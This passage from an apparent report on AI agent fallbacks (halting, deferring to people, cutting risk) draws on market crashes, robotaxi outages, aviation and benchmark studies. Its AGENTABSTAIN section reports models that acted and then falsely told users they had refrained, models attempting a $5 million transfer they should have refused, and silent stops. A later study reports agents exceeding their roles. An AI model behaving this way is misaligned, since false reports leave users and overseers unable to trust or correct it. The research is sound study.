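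These findings are weaker than they sound. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its members' rules. It had no comparison with a similar day without a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually vary most, so some of the calm would have come anyway. The index also fell further after every halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, a global trade body, reached a similarly favourable conclusion about the same four halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, but it also has an interest in the answer.

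The European evidence covers many more halts. Guillaumie and colleagues, most of them at the EU's markets regulator, found 8,896 halts on 3,360 of the roughly 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments they followed from April to December 2016. They compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it. Volatility fell by an average of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the full ten minutes but did not clearly change in the first two. Bid-ask spreads widened by 3.4 basis points in the first two minutes and by 0.8 over the full ten, which made trading slightly more expensive.

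They also tested whether halts help a market find the right price. They estimated how well the price movement before a halt predicted the price ten minutes after it, then measured how much of the unpredicted part was already in the price set by the auction at the end of the halt. It was about a third, compared with 12% for routine midday auctions.

The busiest day in the sample was 24 June 2016, the day of the Betterment pause, with more than a thousand halts. The pattern was different that day, with volatility falling by 16 basis points and spreads narrowing by 33 over ten minutes. When the same share was halted several times in a row, spreads narrowed by 60. These results seem to support Betterment's decision to wait for narrower spreads, and they suggest that pauses help most in a real panic. But the halts may not have caused the improvement, because they begin during extreme movements,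 which tend to fade anyway. The researchers acknowledged that they had no control group. Shares that had almost reached a halt threshold could have served as one, but only about half of the exchanges published their thresholds.

Two earlier studies they summarise point in opposite directions. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that the halts of October 1997 did not calm the market and that trading was harder the next day because traders did not resubmit expired orders. Unlike Goldstein and Kavajecz, Brogaard and Roshak had a comparison group, because the SEC introduced single-share breakers for some shares before others. They found that extreme price moves became rarer and milder in shares with a breaker. The benefit came from having the rule in place, regardless of how well any particular pause worked.

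A pause may also fail to end the disruption that triggered it. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reports that South Korea's main share index fell by nearly 10% during trading on 23 June 2026 and set off the circuit breaker twice that day, which suggests that the first halt did not end the selling.

### When many systems stop separately

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010), a summary of the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, describes a halt that helped and a wave of halts that did damage.

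At 2:32 p.m., a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 there were almost no buyers left. The futures exchange's safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

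Trouble was just starting in the share market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had built systems that paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits. These pauses were fallback policies with a trigger, a halt and a condition for resuming, which was that staff first assess the risks. The staff asked whether the prices were data errors, how much the firm had already lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could cover only some of their usual shares.

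Sell orders kept arriving, many of them automatic orders from small investors. With the usual buyers gone, some matched placeholder quotes never meant for real trades, and shares sold for as little as a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. The regulators concluded that many firms withdrawing at once can cause a crisis, even if a single withdrawal may do little harm.

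The pauses do not explain the whole crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in the index futures that day and on the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The mass withdrawal came in shares, a few minutes after the futures fell. Even while the high-frequency traders stayed active in futures, their trading did not guarantee that others could sell. In one 14-second spell, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

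The five-second halt stopped and restarted trading for everyone in the futures market at the same time. In the share market, firms stopped and restarted separately, and anyone who still had to sell found few buyers. A halt on one exchange can also reduce trading on others that stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a European share's main exchange halted trading in it, activity in the same share on other exchanges dropped sharply as investors waited for the main exchange to set a price.

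The risk of halting AI agents depends on what they do for others. Few outsiders would notice if a thousand savings agents paused their purchases, but if all the agents that normally supply a market's prices paused, everyone who needs to trade would suffer, including the agents' own users. Even if every firm's declaration is accurate, users could still be exposed, because they also need to know how many other agents will stop under the same conditions.

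### Stopping in a live lane

On 31 March 2026, a fleet of robotaxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, including in places where stopping was dangerous. The cars were run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

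GDN Online reported that the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. One rider, a man named Lu, spent nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while trucks passed on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he said the car's emergency line kept disconnecting before he got through on another number. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had rear-ended. The authorities later suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

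The police gave the cause only as a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. The failure may have triggered a fallback that stopped the cars, or it may have left them unable to move, but the difference mattered little to the passengers. A car in a fast lane can be stable and stopped, as SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition requires, but it is hard to argue that the risk there is minimal.

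The size of the stoppage made things worse. Suppose an operator has ten rescue crews, and each takes 20 minutes to reach and clear a stalled car. If a hundred cars stall at once, each crew must clear ten, and the last passengers wait 200 minutes. A help line that can handle one stranded rider may also fail when a hundred call at once. A maker that tests its fallback on one car at a time will not discover these problems.

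### Stopping halfway through a task

Software agents can also stop at the wrong point in a task. If an agent halts halfway through moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, some records are in one place and some in the other, and staff may update a copy that the company is about to delete. A transfer between two accounts carries a similar risk if the agent halts after the money has left the first account and before it has reached the second. Database engineers solved the simplest version of this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. But many of an agent's tasks run across several companies' systems, where no such guarantee exists.

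Whether an agent can halt safely depends heavily on the order of its steps. In a test from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), agents had to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the original flight before they pointed out the contradiction. Halting at that point leaves the traveller with no flight. If an agent checks that the new booking is possible before it cancels the old one, it can stop safely at almost any moment. For tasks like these, a useful declaration would list the points where the agent can stop and specify whether it will finish or reverse the current step before stopping.

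### Whether language-model agents stop when they should

The flight task came from AGENTABSTAIN, a test of 263 pairs of tasks that Liu and colleagues ran on 17 language models in simulated workplaces. Each pair consisted of a task the agent should carry out and a copy with one detail changed so that the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. A model scored only if it got both versions right, so a model that always went ahead or always refused would score zero.

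The tasks involve eight kinds of problem. Five are visible before the work starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, contradictory requirements, unusually high stakes and a lack of suitable tools. The other three appear only during the work, when a tool fails, sources of information conflict or a new risk emerges.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the ordinary tasks on average but handled only 59.1% of the altered ones correctly. They were best at noticing that they lacked a tool (67% of pairs right) and worst when sources conflicted (28%). The low score for conflicting sources matters for regime changes because new data that contradict the old are often one of the first signs of a change.

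The models held back almost equally often whether or not an action would change anything in the simulated world. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and only the lack of funds in the simulated account stopped them. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared partway through, the agent carried on after the warning had appeared in a tool's output.

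What the models did on the altered tasks divides into four outcomes:

- In 59.9% of runs, the model held back and said so.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never told the user that it was holding back.
- In 19.7%, it simply went ahead.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then told the user that it had refrained.

The silent stops did no direct damage, but a user who does not know that an agent has stopped cannot take over from it. False reports of restraint are rarer but worse, because a user who relied on one would have no reason to check for damage. GPT-5.1 produced them in about one in ten of the altered tasks that involved real actions.

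Caution reduces the number of tasks an agent finishes. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the ordinary tasks but handled only 43.6% of the altered ones correctly, while Opus 4.7 managed 76.5% and 79.0%. If 5 in every 100 tasks called for stopping, Flash would fail about 8 of the 95 ordinary tasks and mishandle about 3 of the other 5, while Opus would fail about 22 and mishandle about 1. On these figures, Opus is the better choice only if a mishandled stop does more than about eight times as much harm as a failed ordinary task. That could easily be true of bank transfers, but probably not of restaurant bookings.

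The test is a limited guide to regime changes. Most of its tasks involve flawed requests, and it counts asking a question as a success, so it measures deferring as well as halting. Each model tried each task only once. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but progress has been uneven. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

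Since the models often detected the warning and continued anyway, a maker that declares a halt should probably not rely on the model to carry it out. Liu and colleagues mention a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that examines each action before it runs and blocks it if the instructions are incomplete, a check is missing or the agent lacks authority. Such a checkpoint could also enforce a declared halt by blocking every new action once the trigger has fired.

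### When a halt is the right thing to declare

Three questions help decide whether an agent's declared fallback should be to halt. Can the work done so far be left as it is, or undone? How much can the user lose while the agent is stopped, given how long a restart is likely to take? Who else depends on the agent continuing, especially if similar agents stop at the same time?

| Agent's task | Work so far | Risk while stopped | Others who depend on it | Suitable fallback |
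| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for hotels | Can stand | A good price may disappear | None | Halt |
| Investing savings without debt | Can stand | Normal market risk | Few | Halt for a limited time |
| Trading with borrowed money | Can stand | Losses may exceed the user's own money | Lender | Reduce the position, then halt |
| Supplying prices to a market | Can stand | Losses on shares already held | Everyone trading those shares | Trade in smaller amounts at wider spreads before withdrawing |
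| Driving | Trip unfinished | Collision | Passengers and other drivers | Leave the lane, then stop |
| Moving a database | Inconsistent between checkpoints | Errors multiply as staff keep working | Everyone who uses the data | Finish or reverse the current batch, then halt |

The answers also affect when the agent should stop. The earlier threshold for carrying on, (c + L)/(1 + L), was 88% for a serious failure (L = 4) and a harmless halt (c = 0.4). If halting does damage, as in a fast lane, c is negative. The threshold falls to 60% at c = −1. At c = −4, halting is as bad as failing, so the agent should never choose it. A maker can therefore let its agent stop sooner if it improves the place where the agent comes to rest.

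How long an agent can safely stay halted depends on what it controls. A savings account can be left alone for a day, but a car stopped in a traffic lane may have only seconds before the next vehicle arrives. The declaration should give a maximum length for the halt and state what the agent will do if nobody has restarted it by then.

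## Deferring to a person

An agent that defers to a person may keep control and ask a question, as when a driverless taxi checks with a remote assistant before crossing a junction. Or it may give up control, as an autopilot does when it disconnects. Unlike halting, both options depend on someone being available who knows better than the agent what to do.

### When asking is worth the cost

Research on "learning to defer" deals with programs that can either make a prediction or leave it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the most accurate combination leaves a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to get it right. The comparison applies to each case separately, so an expert who is worse on average may still be the better choice for some cases. Their framework also allows a charge for consulting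 the expert. With the cost of waiting included, the rule is to defer if

expected loss if the agent acts > expected loss if the person decides + cost of asking and waiting

Suppose a mistake costs $100, the agent is right 80% of the time, and the person is right 95% of the time. The agent's expected loss is $20 and the person's is $5, so deferring is worthwhile if asking and waiting cost less than $15. If each minute of waiting costs $1 and asking is free, the agent should ask only when it expects an answer in less than 15 minutes. When the agent can choose among several people, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each person's fee to their expected error, and the best choice is the person with the lowest total.

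Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the program and the deferral rule together, so that the program concentrates on cases the expert finds hard. The program may then be weaker on the cases it normally hands over, which becomes a problem when no expert is available.

Questions also hold each other up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model whose questions join a queue. The cost of one more question includes the expert's time and the extra delay for later questions. As the queue grows, the model should answer more cases itself, including some on which it is less reliable, and once the queue is full it has to answer them all. In their main experiments an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each round of waiting cost 0.03, and the experts cleared a question in 35% of rounds. Their formula then gives the highest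 accuracy at which asking can ever be worthwhile:

1 − (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.35) ≈ 0.69

A model that expects to be right more than 69% of the time should therefore never ask, even when the queue is empty.

The model also needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. Consistency across repeated attempts at a question is one sign, but on a set of medical exam questions a small Qwen model was right only 79% of the time when all twenty of its attempts agreed. Nobody checks the answers the model gives without asking an expert, so a model that becomes overconfident early may stop asking, and its overconfidence then goes uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues addressed this by having the model use a worst-case estimate of its accuracy until it had enough expert answers.

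### Asking for help to avoid disaster

The rule above treats every mistake as a loss to weigh against others. But some mistakes are impossible to recover from, and even a small risk of making one adds up over many decisions. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over a thousand decisions.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, the world contains many kinds of situation, and learning about one kind doesn't help with the others. The agent meets many kinds it hasn't yet asked about, and has to guess what to do.

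The second result is more hopeful. Their algorithm mostly follows what it has learned from the mentor, and asks now and then at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

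- The mentor follows the same policy throughout. For high-stakes uses, the mentor should also be almost always safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that without such a mentor it may be better not to use the agent at all.
- An action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.
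- The mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act.

The guarantee also takes effect slowly. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound on the share of decisions that need a question shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, halving the bound takes 64 times as many decisions. With ten features, it takes about four trillion times as many. An agent may do much better than this in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.

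*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, covers agents that also have a task to do. Under similar assumptions, such an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent.

### Why an abrupt shift weakens the rule

A regime change can break several of these assumptions at once. The conditions become unfamiliar to every agent of the same kind, so they all ask for help at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. The 100 requests an hour keep 1.7 operators busy on average. If conditions change and every vehicle asks every five minutes, there are 12,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 200 operators.

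A company with 20 operators has twelve times as many as it needs on a normal day. After conditions change abruptly, they can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each vehicle gets one answer every 50 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, spends one being helped and waits for the other 45.

The shift may also have reduced the person's advantage over the agent. Suppose that in the $100 example it lowers the agent's accuracy from 80% to 50% and the person's from 95% to 60%. Although the agent is now much less accurate, asking saves only $10, down from $15, because the saving depends on the gap between their accuracies. If the wait grows to 20 minutes at $1 a minute, asking is no longer worthwhile. The right choice may then be to halt or to cut risk, but the rule includes neither option because it compares only the agent's decision with the person's.

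Even without a shift, people are less steady than the theory usually assumes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a program that tracks an expert's recent record and adjusts how often it defers, but it still assumes that the task stays the same, and a regime change alters the task. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also simulates experts who are only sometimes available and whose accuracy can drift between perfect and random.

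### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited for an answer.

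Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the blackout area, so each stopped about twice on average. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. A Stanford CIS commentary noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which car got help first.

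The average load does not explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. Eleven assistants could have handled 7,000 crossings over eleven hours, or about 640 an hour, even if each crossing had taken a minute of someone's time. If staffing was similar in December, the requests must have bunched together, taken longer than a minute each or competed with requests from other cities. The connection was not the bottleneck, since a message takes about a quarter of a second to reach even the assistants abroad.

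Waymo's managers also had to decide when to stop the service. At a hearing in March 2026, they said the cars had coped well in the first hours of the outage, but requests mounted in the evening as restoring power took longer than the power company had estimated. They had not cancelled trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Eventually Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

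Waymo then changed its system so that the cars request help less often. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and cars at dark lights no longer need to contact an assistant. This addresses the cause of the capacity problem. After a shock that affects everyone, many agents need the same answer, so one person can give it to all of them, but a wrong answer then affects every car. Waymo also introduced a way to rank problems by urgency and gave its hotline staff more training.

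Deferring to a person works only for a shock the company has prepared for. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Handing control to someone who is not ready

Waymo's assistants only give advice, which the car can reject, but when an agent hands over control, the person has to understand the situation and act on it within moments. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, causing false speed readings for about a minute. According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. One of the two co-pilots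 took the controls almost immediately and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The controls had also changed. Airbus's flight computers work in three main modes, called laws. In normal law, they limit how far the pilot can raise the nose, so that even pulling the stick all the way back will not stall the aircraft. Alternate law, which the computers switched to when the speed readings failed, lacks this protection. In direct law, the control surfaces simply follow the stick. The co-pilot therefore took over an aircraft that was easier to stall than he was used to, at a high altitude where neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand.

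The handover from the autopilot failed even though a pilot responded within seconds. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the problem. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the readings as invalid. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong. The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

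Experiments with automated cars have measured how long a handover takes. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the system and 6.1 for those who had been reading. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found a much shorter average of 2.7 seconds in a review of 129 studies, partly because many tested urgent situations, in which people react faster.

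People can also react quickly but badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers seven seconds' warning and others five, and those with less time decided sooner but drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these drivers were in simulators and expected a handover, so someone who has not touched the wheel for hours may well do worse. A Level 3 car that gives "several seconds" of notice suits the average driver in these tests but not the slow ones.

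### Handing over too often

Users can get tired of an agent that hands over control at the slightest doubt, even if that seems safe. In automatic mode, the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, uses glucose sensor readings to adjust the background dose of insulin. It leaves this mode if, for example, glucose stays above 300 milligrams per decilitre for an hour. If the sensor readings go missing, the pump delivers a fixed, cautious dose for up to 90 minutes and then returns to manual mode. The user has to deal with the cause, often by doing a finger-prick blood test, before automatic mode can restart.

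Lal and colleagues (2019) followed 79 users of the pump for a year. By three months, at least 22 (28%) had stopped using automatic mode, and by twelve months 26 (33%) had. Sixteen of those 26 blamed sensor problems. Berget and colleagues (2020) studied 92 children and young adults, who spent 65.5% of the time in automatic mode in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth. About 30% had stopped using it by then.

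Neither study had a comparison group, and some people stopped for other reasons, such as trouble getting supplies. Still, the exits protected users from doubtful readings but, together with the alarms, helped drive people away from a mode that improved their glucose control. Medtronic designed the pump's successor, the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often, and its early users kept that mode on more than 90% of the time. Since most alarms for rare events are false, users of any agent that asks a person at every alarm may likewise switch it off, or start approving requests without reading them.

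### Language-model agents under mounting difficulty

Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, studied when language-model agents stop solving problems themselves and turn to people. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering patients in an emergency department. Each job got harder in three stages, as new problems with the equipment, the patient and the staffing added to earlier unsolved ones. Each model did each job five times, for a total of 120 runs.

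The researchers recorded separately whether the agent found another way to advance its task, for example by retrying or switching to a backup tool, and how much it relied on people. The number of runs with such a workaround fell from 104 under light difficulty to 31 under heavy difficulty. Reliance on people rose:

| The agent's proposed action (out of 120 runs) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
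| Involves human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Leaves the core of the task to a person | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Makes an urgent request for help | 0 | 61 | 102 |
| States a limit of the agent's own abilities | 8 | 19 | 34 |

The agent did not always stop its task when it asked for help. Under medium difficulty, it involved people in 111 runs, but in 57 of them it kept the main task going with their support. One registration agent took down a patient's name by voice and stored it locally until staff could take over. A test that recorded only whether the agent had asked for help would miss this difference, which determines how much work is left for the person.

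Many of the requests were vague. Under heavy difficulty, every run involved human support, but the agent directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team in only 62 runs. In 49 runs, the agent also went beyond its role. For example, a registration agent may give first-aid instructions, which could be helpful or dangerous depending on the patient.

The experiment's design partly produced the shift towards people, because the later stages deliberately removed other options. The agents wrote plans but never carried them out, and nobody answered their requests. Bai and colleagues also recorded what the agents did without judging whether it was right, so the results cannot show whether the agents asked too early or too late.

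### What the declaration must add

A declaration that an agent "will ask a person" needs to identify that person, who could be the user, a second contact the user has chosen, or a member of the company's staff. The person also needs the authority to decide. For company staff, the declaration should also give the number of requests they can handle at once, which outsiders can rarely work out. Seven driverless-vehicle companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

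The user also needs to know how long the agent will wait and what it will do in the meantime. How long it can safely wait depends on what it controls, as with a halt, and a maker that relies on people to answer in time should plan for slow replies. Bai and colleagues suggest that a good handover also includes the evidence for the request, the tasks the agent will keep doing, and confirmation that the person has taken over. Without that confirmation, the agent and the person may each assume that the other is in charge.

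Finally, the declaration must specify what the agent will do if nobody answers in time, because deferring alone is not a complete fallback. An agent that trades with borrowed money might message the account holder and a second contact, open no new positions while it waits, and sell enough to repay the loan if neither replies within 20 minutes. Both people may be asleep if a crash happens at three in the morning, so the company should test the sale as carefully as the message.

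## Cutting risk automatically

An agent that de-risks keeps acting, for instance by selling shares or repaying a loan. Its user does not have to wait for a person to reply, and does not stay fully exposed to the market, as they would if the agent halted. But every sale needs a buyer, and a large enough sale lowers the price for everyone, including the user. Unlike halting, selling into a falling market makes the fall slightly worse, and a million agents selling together may make it much worse.

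### Four rules for selling

In portfolio insurance, the user chooses a floor below which their wealth should not fall. In its simplest form, the agent holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the cushion, the amount by which the user's wealth exceeds the floor. If a user has $100, a floor of $80 and a multiplier of 3, the cushion is $20 and the agent holds $60 in shares.

1. The cushion is $20, so the agent holds $60 in shares and $40 in cash.
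2. Share prices fall 10%. The shares are now worth $54, the client has $94 in all, and the cushion is $14.
3. Three times $14 is $42, so the agent sells $12 of shares.
4. If prices fall another 10%, the client loses $4.20 more and the agent sells another $8.40.

When prices fall gradually, the agent reduces the holding as the cushion shrinks, and the client stays above the floor. The protection fails if prices drop faster than the agent can sell. A sudden fall of a third costs the client $20, which is the whole cushion, and anything larger breaks the floor. With a multiplier of 5, a sudden fall of just over 20% would break it.

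The rule also costs money when prices recover. If shares returned to their starting price after the first sale, the client would have $98.67 instead of $100, because the agent sold at the lower price. A robo-adviser that keeps its clients 60% in shares trades in the opposite direction, so after the same 10% fall it would buy $2.40 of shares.

A volatility target limits how much a portfolio's value swings. If the target is 10% a year and the agent's estimate of the swings rises to 20%, the agent halves the holding. The estimate rises after any large move, so the agent may sell even after prices rise sharply. A drawdown cut is cruder. The agent sells a fixed share of the portfolio, perhaps half, once the portfolio's value falls a set percentage from its peak.

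A stop order is an instruction to a broker to sell a share once it trades at or below a chosen price. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains in *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016) that the order then becomes a market order, which the broker must carry out promptly at whatever price is available. A stop-limit order adds a lowest acceptable price, so the share may go unsold.

Each of these rules can feed on its own effects, because selling lowers prices and lower prices lead to more selling. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for this in the case of portfolio insurance. Suppose that portfolios like the one above make up 10% of the market, and that selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 2%. After a 1% fall, these portfolios sell shares worth 1.2% of their own value, or 0.12% of the market's. That lowers prices by another 0.24%, which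 leads to a smaller round of sales, and so on. The total fall is

1% / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 1.3%

If insured portfolios make up 30% of the market, 0.24 becomes 0.72 and the total fall is about 3.6%. Above about 42%, each round of selling is larger than the last, so the fall never ends in this simple model.

### October 1987

Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the assets covered by portfolio insurance at perhaps $60 billion, up from about $15 billion two years earlier. A member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash gives a range of $60–90 billion in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

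Portfolio insurance clients were mostly large institutions such as pension funds. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) says they were promised smaller losses in a falling market without giving up the gains in a rising one, much as if they had bought a put option (the right to sell at a fixed price). The strategy was also supposed to cost less than an option. But the seller of an option must pay, whereas portfolio insurance depended on finding buyers as prices fell. A week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

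From Wednesday 14 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax change pushed prices down, and by Friday the S&P 500 had lost more than 9% in a week. The insurers ran their models only from time to time and sold in batches, so they began Monday with a backlog of sales. Other institutions had guessed this and tried to sell first.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. According to the Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold index futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Insurers normally sold futures because it was cheaper than selling shares. But S&P 500 futures fell 29%, while the index fell about 20%, so an insurer that sold futures late in the day got a price well below the index level.

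A one-day fall of 22.6% would have left the client in the worked example with $86.44, still above the floor. But the agent would then have had to sell $27 of the remaining $46 in shares, in a market with few buyers. With a multiplier of 5, the client would already have been below the floor.

The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb limited selling, which encouraged the insurers to adopt strategies that needed far more buyers than there were. Each strategy might have worked if few others had used it.

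Accounts differ on how much portfolio insurance deepened the crash. The task force thought that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" had turned an ordinary decline into something worse. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), doubted the theory of a selling cascade and argued that it could explain at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices. Even $60 billion was only about 2% of the value of all US shares, and Carlson also points to overloaded trading systems and record demands for collateral. Either way, the clients' floor depended on being able to sell, which became hardest when they most needed to do it.

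### 24 August 2015

Stop orders are simpler than portfolio insurance, and brokers often recommend them to ordinary investors. On 24 August 2015, US markets opened after steep falls abroad. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug 15 Flash Crash* (2016) reports that within 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 had traded over 10% below their previous close.

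Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reviewed the morning for the New York Stock Exchange in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. In the first half hour, market orders on the exchange accounted for 6.5 times as many shares as on an average July day. Many appeared to be stop orders triggered by falling prices. Buyers and sellers were also offering to trade much less than usual. In two of the most heavily traded funds, the amount on offer at the best prices was about 80% lower than in July. Some market makers' systems had probably mistaken the extreme prices for data errors and shut themselves down. If so, some investors' fallbacks were selling shares while market makers' fallbacks stopped those firms from buying as they usually would.

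During the day, 657 shares and funds traded more than 20% below their previous close. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day. More than 60% of these pauses came when a price was rising too fast, so they slowed the recovery.

Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had set stop orders to sell his clients' funds if they fell by 15%. Prices dropped so fast that the funds sold at losses of about 30%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), and his clients lost $5.5 million in three minutes. By midday most prices were back near their pre-opening levels, so an investor who sold a $100 fund for $70 at 9:35 would have avoided most of that loss by holding it.

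The industry's rules defined a stop order accurately, but its common name, "stop-loss order", suggests a limit on losses that it does not provide. In May 2016, FINRA urged brokers to tell customers, as they place an order, that the stop price is not guaranteed, that a brief dip can trigger a sale, and that stop orders can make prices fall further. It also suggested making stop-limit orders the default. With a stop at $85 and a limit of $80, the investor would not have sold the $100 fund for $70 and would have kept it through the recovery. In a lasting crash, the same limit could leave the investor holding the fund as its price keeps falling.

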